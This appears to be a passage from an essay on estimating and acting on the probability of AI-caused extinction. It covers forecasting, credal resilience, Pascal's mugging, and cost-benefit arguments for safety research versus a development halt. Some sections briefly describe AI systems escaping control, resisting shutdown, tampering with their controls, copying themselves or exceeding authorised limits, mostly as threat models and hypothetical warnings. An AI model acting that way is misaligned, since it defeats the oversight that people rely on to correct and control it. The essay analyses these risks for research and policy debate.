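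The numbers are so large because the floor of 1% matters for only one event in a hundred, and luck on the other 99 hides its effect. A test of only rare events would need far fewer questions. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. If 1% were right, about three of the events should happen, and the chance that none would is about 5%. A few hundred questions could expose a large exaggeration. But they would have to be about something other than extinction from AI, and a forecaster who is good at judging rare floods may not be good at judging a new technology.

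Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, whose members often worry about extinction. One popular scoring rule also infinitely penalises anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to report the top of their range. That incentive can't explain the tournament's extinction figures, because the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. But the published medians now give participants in any future tournament an obvious answer to predict, so later estimates could agree more closely without new evidence.

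Nobody can check whether averaging improves estimates of extinction, but an average can be better than a typical expert's guess if each expert has noticed something different. In that case, Shendruk, who calls a p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", goes too far in saying that averaging many experts' numbers doesn't help if none of them has a basis.

### Deciding without an estimate

A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide what to do about AI. If it rejects restrictions because it has no reliable number, it acts as it would if it thought the risk was small. A reader raised a similar objection to AI as Normal Technology, in which Narayanan and Kapoor write that policies restricting AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. The reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk.

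They answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. That is a reasonable principle for a liberal government, but it only settles who must give reasons and isn't evidence that the danger is low.

In the Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, the blogger Scott Alexander defends giving probabilities for one-off events. He argues that people will call such events likely or unlikely anyway, and that a percentage makes their meaning clearer. An example from Narayanan and Kapoor supports his point, though they use it to show that people interpret the same number very differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. If she had left out the number, her listeners would not have learned how much risk she thought was compatible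 with optimism.

Alexander also denies that giving an exact probability means claiming exact knowledge. He would give heads a 50% chance on a fair coin, and the same on a coin that he suspects is biased without knowing which way. The number describes how likely he thinks heads is, not how much he knows about the coin. He cites research in which superforecasters who said 23% were closer to the truth than if they had rounded to 20%. However, that research used questions whose answers people could check, so it doesn't show that the second digit of anyone's p(doom) is meaningful. Alexander says that people should treat their probabilities about AI as more tentative than those about elections.

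A commenter under *Probabilities prioritization and bayesian mindset* points out that a measure that halves a risk does so whether the risk is 27.45% or something else, and that decision makers would rather hear about the measure than the decimals. This is true when they are choosing between measures that cost the same, but to decide whether halving the risk is worth a hundred billion dollars, they need at least a rough idea of its size.

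Some inputs to the three-part estimate can also be tested long before 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, because such events happen often enough for a forecaster's record to be informative. The third factor depends heavily on when dangerous systems arrive, so if someone keeps misjudging the pace of AI, others have reason to doubt that person's estimate of it. But the milestone has to be meaningful. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The two agreed with the number but thought it had little bearing on policy, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

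### Resilience and ranges

Two people can both say 4% when one has studied the question for years and the other has just guessed. Philosophers call this a difference in resilience, meaning how little a credence would move in response to new evidence. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Credal resilience* illustrates it with two coins. A person has tested coin A thoroughly and found it fair but knows nothing about coin B, so they give each a 50% chance of heads. Then each coin lands heads four times in a row. If the earlier test of coin A was 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, and the person started with no idea of either coin's bias, a standard formula puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 50.2% for coin A and 83% for coin B.

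A 4% estimate of extinction risk is much more like the belief about coin B. Someone who holds it might see a 90% chance that the next ten years of research will lower it to 1%, and a 10% chance that they will raise it to 31%. Weighted by their chances, those two outcomes average 4%, as they should, because anyone who expected a different average ought to change their estimate now. So a person can consistently estimate 4% and expect that the number will probably fall. Low resilience usually makes research more valuable, because research can improve a decision only if it can change someone's mind.

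Some philosophers go further and say that poor evidence calls for an imprecise credence, which is a range of probabilities rather than a single one. Adam Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (2010) gives the example of a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary, so a range such as 10% to 80% seems to reflect the evidence better.

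Elga nevertheless argues that a perfectly rational person would always give a claim a single probability, though two such people might give different ones. He imagines someone who knows in advance that they will be offered two bets on a claim. Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, while bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, so it makes no sense to refuse both. Anyone who gives the claim a probability below 60% will want bet A, and anyone who gives it more than 40% will want bet B, so a person with a single probability will always want at least one. But someone whose range runs from 10% to 80% has no clear reason to accept either, and several proposed rules for acting on ranges let that person refuse both and give up a guaranteed $5.

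Acting on the midpoint of the range would avoid this. The person would then treat the chance of toothpaste as exactly 45% and pay at most $45 for a ticket that is worth $100 if the next object is toothpaste. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of having a range, because evidence too poor to justify an exact probability also seems too poor to justify an exact price.

His argument concerns ideally rational people who care only about money. Everyone else can still usefully give a range to show how much they haven't worked out, even if they need a single number to act.

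### What the midpoint of a product conveys

Small doubts about the parts of an estimate become a large doubt about their product. The ranges in this table are invented.

| Factor | Low | High | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is on course to cause extinction | 2% | 20% | 11% |
| Added effort would prevent it | 30% | 80% | 55% |
| Twenty years bring enough progress | 20% | 70% | 45% |
| **All three** | **0.12%** | **11.2%** | **2.7%** |

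The highest joint probability is 93 times the lowest, although no factor varies more than tenfold. Knowing that the first factor is exactly 6% would narrow the range to 0.36%–3.4%, which is more than knowing either of the other factors exactly would narrow it.

The 2.7% is the product of the three midpoints. The halfway point between 0.12% and 11.2% is 5.7%, and their geometric mean is 1.2%. Any of these three figures could be described as "around the middle". If every value in each range is equally likely, and the factors vary independently, then 2.7% is the average and a sensible figure to use in a decision. Without those assumptions, we can infer very little from it about the true probability, and anyone who quotes it alone hides the possibility of 0.2% or 10%.

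The range can also mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* treats an imprecise belief as a set of complete probability assignments, and warns that upper and lower limits leave out some of the information in the set. The ranges in the table leave out which values belong together. Suppose someone can't decide whether alignment is hard, which would make the factors 20%, 30% and 20%, or easy, which would make them 2%, 80% and 70%. The two views span the full range of each factor, but the joint estimate is 1.2% on the first and 1.1% on the second, so this person can be very unsure about every factor and still have almost no doubt about their product. Real views won't cancel out so neatly, but a fair range for a joint estimate has to come from whole views about AI, not from the lowest and highest figures for each factor.

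Christiano advises treating his own figures as having half a significant figure, and the same advice suits numbers like these. Half a figure might distinguish only 1%, 3%, 10% and 30%, so Hanania's 4.32% would count as 3%. Christiano also says that he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, which amounts to doubling or halving the odds. The same variation would move 4% to anywhere between 2% and 8%, and that range reflects only one person's changes of mind.

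### Giving weight to people who disagree

Taking other people's opinions seriously tends to raise a low estimate. Suppose someone at 1% admits a 5% chance that a person who says 30% has judged the evidence correctly. The new estimate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30% = 2.45%.

Giving the same weight to someone who says zero lowers the estimate only to 0.95%. The effects differ because 30% is 29 points above 1%, while zero is just one point below it. Yudkowsky's p(doom) is above 95%, according to a table Shendruk published, and giving even 95% a weight of just 2% raises an estimate of 1% to 2.9%. Anyone who stays at 1% after considering his view may be judging his arguments fairly, but must therefore be confident that he is wrong, giving him at most about a one in a hundred chance of being right.

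The same arithmetic would let anybody raise other people's estimates by saying a large number. Narayanan and Kapoor use the hypothetical example of their predicting an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. A reader who gave their prediction a weight of 5% would have to accept at least a 4% chance of a landing, which is absurd. The weight given to an estimate has to depend on the reasons behind it, and an estimate offered without reasons deserves almost no weight.

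An ordinary average is appropriate here because the 5% is the chance that the other person is right. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, as Robins considered doing, would raise the 1% to only about 1.2%. But with that method, giving any weight to an estimate of zero makes the result zero, which is hard to defend unless the person who says zero has a proof.

The joint estimate rises less than the first factor if the pessimist also thinks extinction is harder to prevent. If the person at 1% gives the two later factors a combined 36%, as Hanania does, and the person at 30% gives them 10%, the weighted joint estimate is 0.95 × 1% × 36% + 0.05 × 30% × 10%, or about 0.5%. Raising the first factor to 2.45% and keeping the later factors at 36% would give almost 0.9%.

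### Discounting a long argument

People can also have good reasons to change their views less than an argument seems to require. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, urged this caution in blog posts about taking expected-value estimates literally and about what he called sequence thinking and cluster thinking. A sequence thinker follows one chain of reasoning and acts on its conclusion. A cluster thinker looks at the question from several angles and limits the influence of each according to how solid it is, so that one mistake can't decide the answer.

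Statisticians have a standard method for this kind of discount. Suppose someone estimates a risk at 0.1% from background knowledge, give or take a factor of about three, and at 10% from a detailed argument, give or take a factor of ten. On a scale where each step is a factor of ten, the two estimates are two steps apart, with uncertainties of half a step and one step. The method weights each estimate by one divided by the square of its uncertainty, so the background estimate counts four times as much as the one from the argument. The result is a fifth of the way up the scale from 0.1% to 10%, at about 0.25%. If the estimate from the argument were accurate to a quarter of a step, or a factor of about 1.8, it would count four times as much as the background estimate, and the result would be about 4%.

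So a person can follow an argument for 10%, find no mistake in it, and still reasonably settle on a much lower probability. How much lower depends on the background figure, and for AI the reference classes give figures too far apart to provide a reliable one. Long arguments that AI will be safe deserve the same suspicion. An estimate may also include the discount already. Hanania's 12% allows for eight ways the pessimists could be wrong, so lowering it again because their argument is long would partly count the same doubts twice.

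### Whether better evidence could come in time

Evidence about the second and third factors can accumulate without much danger. Governments can practise inspecting data centres before they agree to any limits. If inspectors keep missing hidden chips, an enforceable halt is less likely. Forecasters can check their predicted AI milestones against events every year, and researchers can repeat their alignment tests on each new generation of models.

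The first factor is more difficult. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, point out that people shouldn't test by experiment whether AI causes extinction unless they already feel sure that it doesn't. Even getting indirect evidence usually requires building powerful AI, which increases the risk if the risk is real.

They therefore look at what theory could do. They consider the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction, but take no position on whether it is true. They call it Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, after the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The argument for it has four premises: people can't specify their values perfectly, a slightly wrong goal gives an AI reasons to take apart its surroundings for resources, humans depend on those surroundings, and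 a powerful enough AI will get around any restriction.

The paper lists five conditions that a model must meet before it can help anyone judge this argument:

- Its designers must have tried to make it a reasonably accurate picture of the real problem.
- It can't treat things people care about, such as harm, as simple built-in facts. A model in which the AI chooses between buttons marked "help" and "harm" would be useless.
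- The AI must be able to change or dismantle almost anything in the model.
- Some outcome in the model must represent human extinction.
- The AI must have some realistic way round its restrictions, such as persuading people, copying itself, tampering with the controls or doing something its designers didn't foresee.

Each condition makes the model more complicated, and nobody can work out mathematically what an AI's best strategy would be in the real world, which meets all five. Experts have solved some variants of poker, but those solutions provide no evidence about extinction. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that existing scientific methods might be unable to detect the danger, if it exists. They leave open the possibility that the question can be divided into smaller ones that researchers can study separately. For example, a researcher could test how often today's systems tamper with their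 controls, without waiting for a system that could cause extinction.

Such tests may give a warning, but people can't count on one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI is on course to cause extinction. Suppose also that a clear warning, such as a system that escapes and resists shutdown, would come early enough to act on in 60% of the cases heading for extinction, and would appear in 10% of the others. If the warning comes, the estimate should rise to 40%. If it doesn't, the estimate should fall only to 4.7%, because 40% of the dangerous cases give no usable warning.

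The joint estimate could change much less. Suppose it was 1.2% before the warning, from a 10% chance of extinction, a 36% chance that it is preventable and a 33% chance that twenty years can bring progress. A system that nobody can shut down is also evidence that prevention is difficult and that time is short, so the second factor might drop to 25% and the third to 20%. With the chance of extinction quadrupled to 40%, the joint estimate would then be 2%, less than twice what it was.

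## What a probability of a few per cent justifies doing

Hanania thinks a 4% chance of a preventable extinction is enough to justify some people working on the problem. He is right if their work would reduce that risk by enough to outweigh the money, time and benefits that people give up for it. This is much easier to show for a research grant than for a worldwide halt to AI development, so people who agree on the 4% can still disagree about what to do.

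### A minimal case for acting

In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, Chappell (2026) addresses people who think AI risk isn't worth discussing. He argues that humanity will eventually build superintelligence, that reasonable people should allow at least a 1% chance of its arriving within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it. He adds that even if progress is slow, people might gradually lose control of their future. Since society shouldn't neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment, he concludes that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautions, though he leaves open which precautions.

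The 1% is the chance of building something humanity might not survive, not the chance of extinction. If superintelligence had a 10% chance of killing everyone, the risk of extinction within those five years would be only 0.1%. Chappell therefore asks for action at a much lower risk than Hanania's 12%.

Chappell's argument doesn't include the premise that action would help. A commenter under the essay, fergusq, thinks it wouldn't, because nobody can do research on a technology that doesn't exist. Fergusq adds that companies, universities and governments already take the risk seriously, so AI safety would be a poor choice of cause even if the 1% were right. The three-part estimate fills this gap because it includes the chance that added effort would succeed. The claim that there is nothing to study has also become harder to defend since January, because companies have had to contain AI systems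 that exceeded their authorised limits.

Another commenter asks whether Chappell's reasoning would also require giving Hinduism more than a 1% chance of being true, since over a billion people believe it and the stakes are high. A third replies that human-level AI breaks no known law of physics and that technically skilled companies are trying to build it. That is a good answer, but it supports the 1% with evidence about AI rather than with the stakes, which can make a small probability matter more without making it larger.

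### Pascal's mugging

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment about how choosing actions by their expected value can go wrong. Yudkowsky coined the name in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later wrote a version in which a mugger promises Blaise Pascal an astronomical reward for his wallet. Pascal barely believes him, but the reward is so large that handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it.

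In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour moves the story to a pub and makes human extinction the stakes. A stranger tells one of Pascal's descendants that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. The stranger says the brewery that makes the pub's beer also develops vaccines but is £2 short on its electricity bill, so humanity's survival depends on the descendant buying the stranger a pint. The descendant gives the plague a one in a billion chance of being real and, if it is, the pint a one in a million chance of making the difference.

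The combined probability is one in a quadrillion. But the Earth could support ten quadrillion future lives, so the pint saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity will almost certainly die out early for some other reason, which lowers the expected value to a tenth of a life. That is still well worth £2, so he pays.

The mugger then points out that everything Pascal does has some tiny chance of causing extinction. If he drives to one shop rather than another, he might crash into an envoy who was about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal hopes that such possibilities cancel out. The mugger answers that they won't cancel exactly, and that with so many lives at stake, even the smallest difference determines what Pascal must do. Pascal would have to plan his whole life around far-fetched stories, and might even have to commit murder.

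A high chance of doom doesn't answer critics who call AI safety a Pascal's mugging, though its defenders often cite it in reply. Suppose an asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting the Earth, and a stranger offers to deflect it by magic in return for your wallet. The 50% chance is no reason to pay him, because the chance that paying him would prevent the impact is almost zero. Hanania's 4% doesn't answer the critics either, because it isn't the chance that any one person will make the difference.

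A government or a large funder can make a much bigger difference than one person. A programme that lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points has a net one in a thousand chance of saving everyone, so in expectation it saves about 8 million of the 8 billion people now alive. If 1,000 people carry out the programme, each accounts on average for a one in a million chance of saving everyone, or 8,000 lives in expectation. That chance is small, but it is a billion times as large as the one in Balfour's pub.

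People often act on chances this small or smaller. Pilots practise for emergencies that most of them will never face, and citizens vote in elections that a single vote almost never decides. If a voter has a one in ten million chance of deciding an election, and the better party would make each of 20 million people £100 better off, the vote is worth £200 to the country in expectation, which seems a good enough reason to cast it.

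Small contributions also add up. If all 1,000 workers stayed at home because each thought a one-in-a-million chance was negligible, the programme would not happen, and the expected loss would be 8 million lives. The mugger's pint isn't part of a larger effort like this, because once Pascal has paid the brewery's bill, a thousand more pints would do nothing for the vaccine.

AI safety resembles a mugging in that its probabilities are poorly grounded. A voter can learn from past elections how often the result is close, but a safety researcher's estimate of a one in a million chance of preventing extinction depends on guesses, such as how much each doubling of effort cuts the risk. Still, a rough estimate can be useful. Someone who could save 100 lives over a career by donating to charity would do as much good with a one in 80 million chance of preventing extinction. The researcher's estimate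 could therefore be 80 times too high, and safety work would still do as much good as donating. If the estimate were 1,000 times too high, safety work would be expected to save only eight lives, and donating would clearly be better.

The same comparison gives Pascal a reason to refuse the mugger if he counts only people alive today. A one in a quadrillion chance of saving 8 billion people saves eight millionths of a life on average, so by handing over £2 Pascal would be paying £250,000 per life. If a charity could save a life for £5,000, his £2 would do 50 times as much good there.

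### Ignoring very small probabilities

The philosopher Bradley Monton defends a more direct answer to the mugger, which is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. But any threshold looks arbitrary, and people applying it can reach different decisions depending on how they divide up their actions.

If people should ignore any probability below one in a million, then 2,000 researchers who each have a one in two million chance of preventing extinction should all ignore that chance. But together they lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which their funder shouldn't ignore. Likewise, a driver might face a one in two million chance of dying on each trip from not wearing a seat belt. Ignoring that risk every time would add up to a 1.5% chance of death over 30,000 trips.

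Applying the threshold to whole policies, such as never wearing a seat belt, solves both problems but raises the question of which actions belong together. For AI, the exact threshold may not matter much, because any threshold between one in a billion and one in a trillion would exclude the mugger's pint and keep the researcher's one-in-a-million chance. A researcher whose real chance was below one in a trillion would save, on average, less than a hundredth of a present life, so few people would want the job in order to save lives.

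### Counting only people alive today

Longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's long-term future, often argue that we should prevent extinction because it would rule out an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, object that this argument would justify too much. On Balfour's figure of ten quadrillion future lives, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth 10 billion lives, more than everyone now alive. A government that accepted this would have to demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject that.

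Shulman and Thornley instead use cost-benefit analysis, which governments already apply to other policies, and count only the present generation. They start from published estimates of the risks over the next century: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these come to about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. Assuming that each such catastrophe kills at least 5 billion people, they estimate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

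The same method gives about 0.6%, rather than 1%, for AI alone, and this may be too high because people could survive some existential catastrophes. If the risk from AI were 1% a century instead of 10%, an American's chance of dying from it within a decade would be about 0.06%. That is still more than half the risk from car accidents, which governments spend a great deal to prevent.

Some precautions, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, do little for people alive today. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend only as much on these as the present public is willing to pay.

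Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, puts a dollar value on reducing the risk from AI. US agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person. That is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000. Spread over twenty years, it is about 6% of GDP a year. This is the most that would be worth paying, and only if the money removed the whole risk.

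Jones therefore builds a model in which spending may not reduce the risk. It assumes a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years and gives no weight to future generations. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year, or 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%. After trying many combinations of assumptions, Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is usually justified.

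The 15.8% looks too high on Jones's own figures. Spending that much for ten years would cost 1.58 years' GDP, but he values removing all the removable risk at only 0.6 years' GDP. The model seems to measure the benefit in years of consumption and the cost in ten-year periods. If both are measured in years, the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is nothing. Spending becomes worthwhile only if the removable risk exceeds about 1.2%, and Jones assumes it is 0.5%.

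The three-part estimate measures something close to that removable risk. If the danger came within ten years, Hanania's 4.3% would justify spending in the corrected model, but the 0.14% based on the superforecasters' estimate would not.

However, the model's estimate of what the first dollars can do is very pessimistic. It implies that $29 billion, a thousandth of US GDP, would remove only 0.07% of the removable risk. In the doubling model, doing as much safety work again as has been done so far might remove 5%. Jones also gives a simpler calculation, in which 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01%. That is a cut of about 0.7% per doubling, which is still cautious. It justifies spending 1.8% of one year's GDP, or 0.18% a year over ten years, which for the United States is about $52 billion a year. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) cites an estimate that spending on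 reducing catastrophic AI risks was about $50 million in 2020. This spending has surely grown since, but probably not a thousandfold.

So the case for spending more holds even for people who don't care about future generations, but it requires some idea of how much safety a dollar buys. A commenter under *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* raises this objection to Jones's paper, noting that many people in the field accuse one another of making the danger worse. The commenter would worry about the effect of suddenly spending $100 billion a year. That is a good reason to increase funding gradually and check what it achieves.

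### How much risk faster growth is worth

Precaution also does harm if it delays the benefits of AI. Growiec and Prettner ask how large a risk of extinction a planner who wants to maximise human welfare would accept in order to build AI that can do all economically valuable work. In their model, the economy grows by 30% a year instead of 1.75% if all goes well, but everyone dies at once if the AI is misaligned.

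The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists represent with a number called θ (theta). These are the results when the planner discounts future welfare by 3% a year:

| θ | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

When θ is above 1, welfare can't rise above a certain level, however wealthy people become, so growth can't make up for much risk of death. Growiec and Prettner consider a θ of 1.5 realistic. At that value, the planner would refuse to build AI even if the risk of extinction were 0.38%, the superforecasters' estimate.

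The 0.28% also depends on how close people already are to the ceiling. In the model, life has no value at some minimum level of consumption, and the results in the table fit a present level about 47,000 times that minimum. This is like assuming that people who now consume $47,000 a year would find life worth living on anything above $1. They are so near the ceiling that further growth would add almost nothing. If present consumption were 50 times the minimum, the same formula would give an acceptable risk of about 9% for a θ of 1.5, and about 1% for a θ of 2. A planner with the 9% limit would build AI at the 3% risk estimated by the experts in the 2022 tournament, but not at Hanania's 12%.

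The planner should use Hanania's 12%, not his 4%, because refusing to build AI would also avoid the deaths that no safety measure could have prevented. Real governments can't refuse on behalf of the whole world, but they have other choices, such as building AI later or more carefully. A low limit on acceptable risk therefore isn't in itself an argument for giving up AI forever.

Longer lives could justify taking more risk than greater wealth could. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises an earlier model by Jones in which explosive growth is worth the risk only if θ is close to 1 or people expect to live much longer. A person with 40 years left, who would have 80 if AI cured most diseases, might accept up to a 50% chance of immediate death if they cared only about their own expected years of life. If AI added only four years, the limit would be about 9%.

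### What caution costs

Hanania expects AI to be a massive benefit if it doesn't destroy humanity, because he can think of few voluntarily adopted technologies that made the world worse in the long run. He fears an indefinite delay, and cites nuclear power as a precedent.

The comparison with nuclear power is a fair warning that delay can do harm. Countries that avoided nuclear power out of fear of accidents often burned more coal, whose pollution kills people every year but attracts less attention than a reactor accident. Restrictions can also outlast the reasons for them. But no reactor accident could kill everyone. A country that was too cautious about nuclear power can still build reactors later, whereas nobody can correct a mistake that causes extinction.

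Delaying AI could lead to many deaths. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, 6 million more people would die for each year of delay. A one-year delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by 0.075 percentage points to save as many people in expectation as it lets die. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the delay would have to lower the risk by 0.375 points.

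A long halt would also give governments a great deal of power. To enforce it, they would need to track specialised chips, inspect data centres and punish anyone who trained a forbidden model. Officials who control access to the most powerful technology could favour their allies or keep it for themselves. Hanania applauds people who worry about AI as long as they look for narrow technical fixes "instead of lobbying for government control over the industry".

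He doesn't say how likely such abuse is, and doing nothing might also concentrate power, if one company or government gets superintelligence before anyone else. Still, a halt that lowered the risk of extinction by two percentage points would be much less attractive if it also raised the risk of a permanent dictatorship by one point.

### Why 4% can support research but not a halt

The next table shows how much each measure would have to lower the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. For research, it assumes that the programme costs $100 billion and includes only the benefit to 340 million Americans, at $10 million a life. For a halt, it compares the lives lost through delay with the 8 billion people extinction would kill.

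| Measure | Fall in risk needed, in percentage points | Share of Hanania's 4.3% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion of research | 0.003 | 0.07% |
| One-year halt, if AI would prevent a tenth of deaths | 0.075 | 1.7% |
| Ten-year halt, if AI would prevent a tenth of deaths | 0.75 | 17% |
| Ten-year halt, if AI would prevent half of deaths | 3.75 | 87% |

The figures for a halt leave out lost economic growth and the danger of abuse by governments, both of which would make a halt less attractive. They also leave out future generations and treat every death alike, although most people who die in a given year are old and extinction would kill children too. Counting future generations and giving more weight to the deaths of the young would favour a halt.

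Someone who accepts Hanania's 4.3% can therefore support the research even if they expect it to remove only a tiny part of the preventable risk. To support a ten-year halt, they must believe it would remove at least a sixth of that risk, and perhaps nearly all of it. They must also believe that governments could enforce it and that no milder measure would work almost as well.

A ten-year halt lowers the eventual risk only if people use the time to make AI safer. Otherwise they will face the same danger when development restarts, although everyone will have had ten more years of life. In the doubling model, ten extra years of work at the pace assumed earlier would lower a 10% risk by about 0.7 percentage points. That is roughly enough to justify the halt if AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, but only a fifth of the reduction needed if AI would prevent half. Yudkowsky and Soares can defend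 a much longer halt because they think extinction is very likely without one and that other measures would fail.

People with lower estimates have a weaker case for a halt but can still favour research. At the joint estimate of 0.14%, the research in the table would need to remove about 2% of the preventable risk to be justified, while a one-year halt would need to remove more than half. A ten-year halt could not save enough lives to make up for the delay, even if it removed all the preventable risk.
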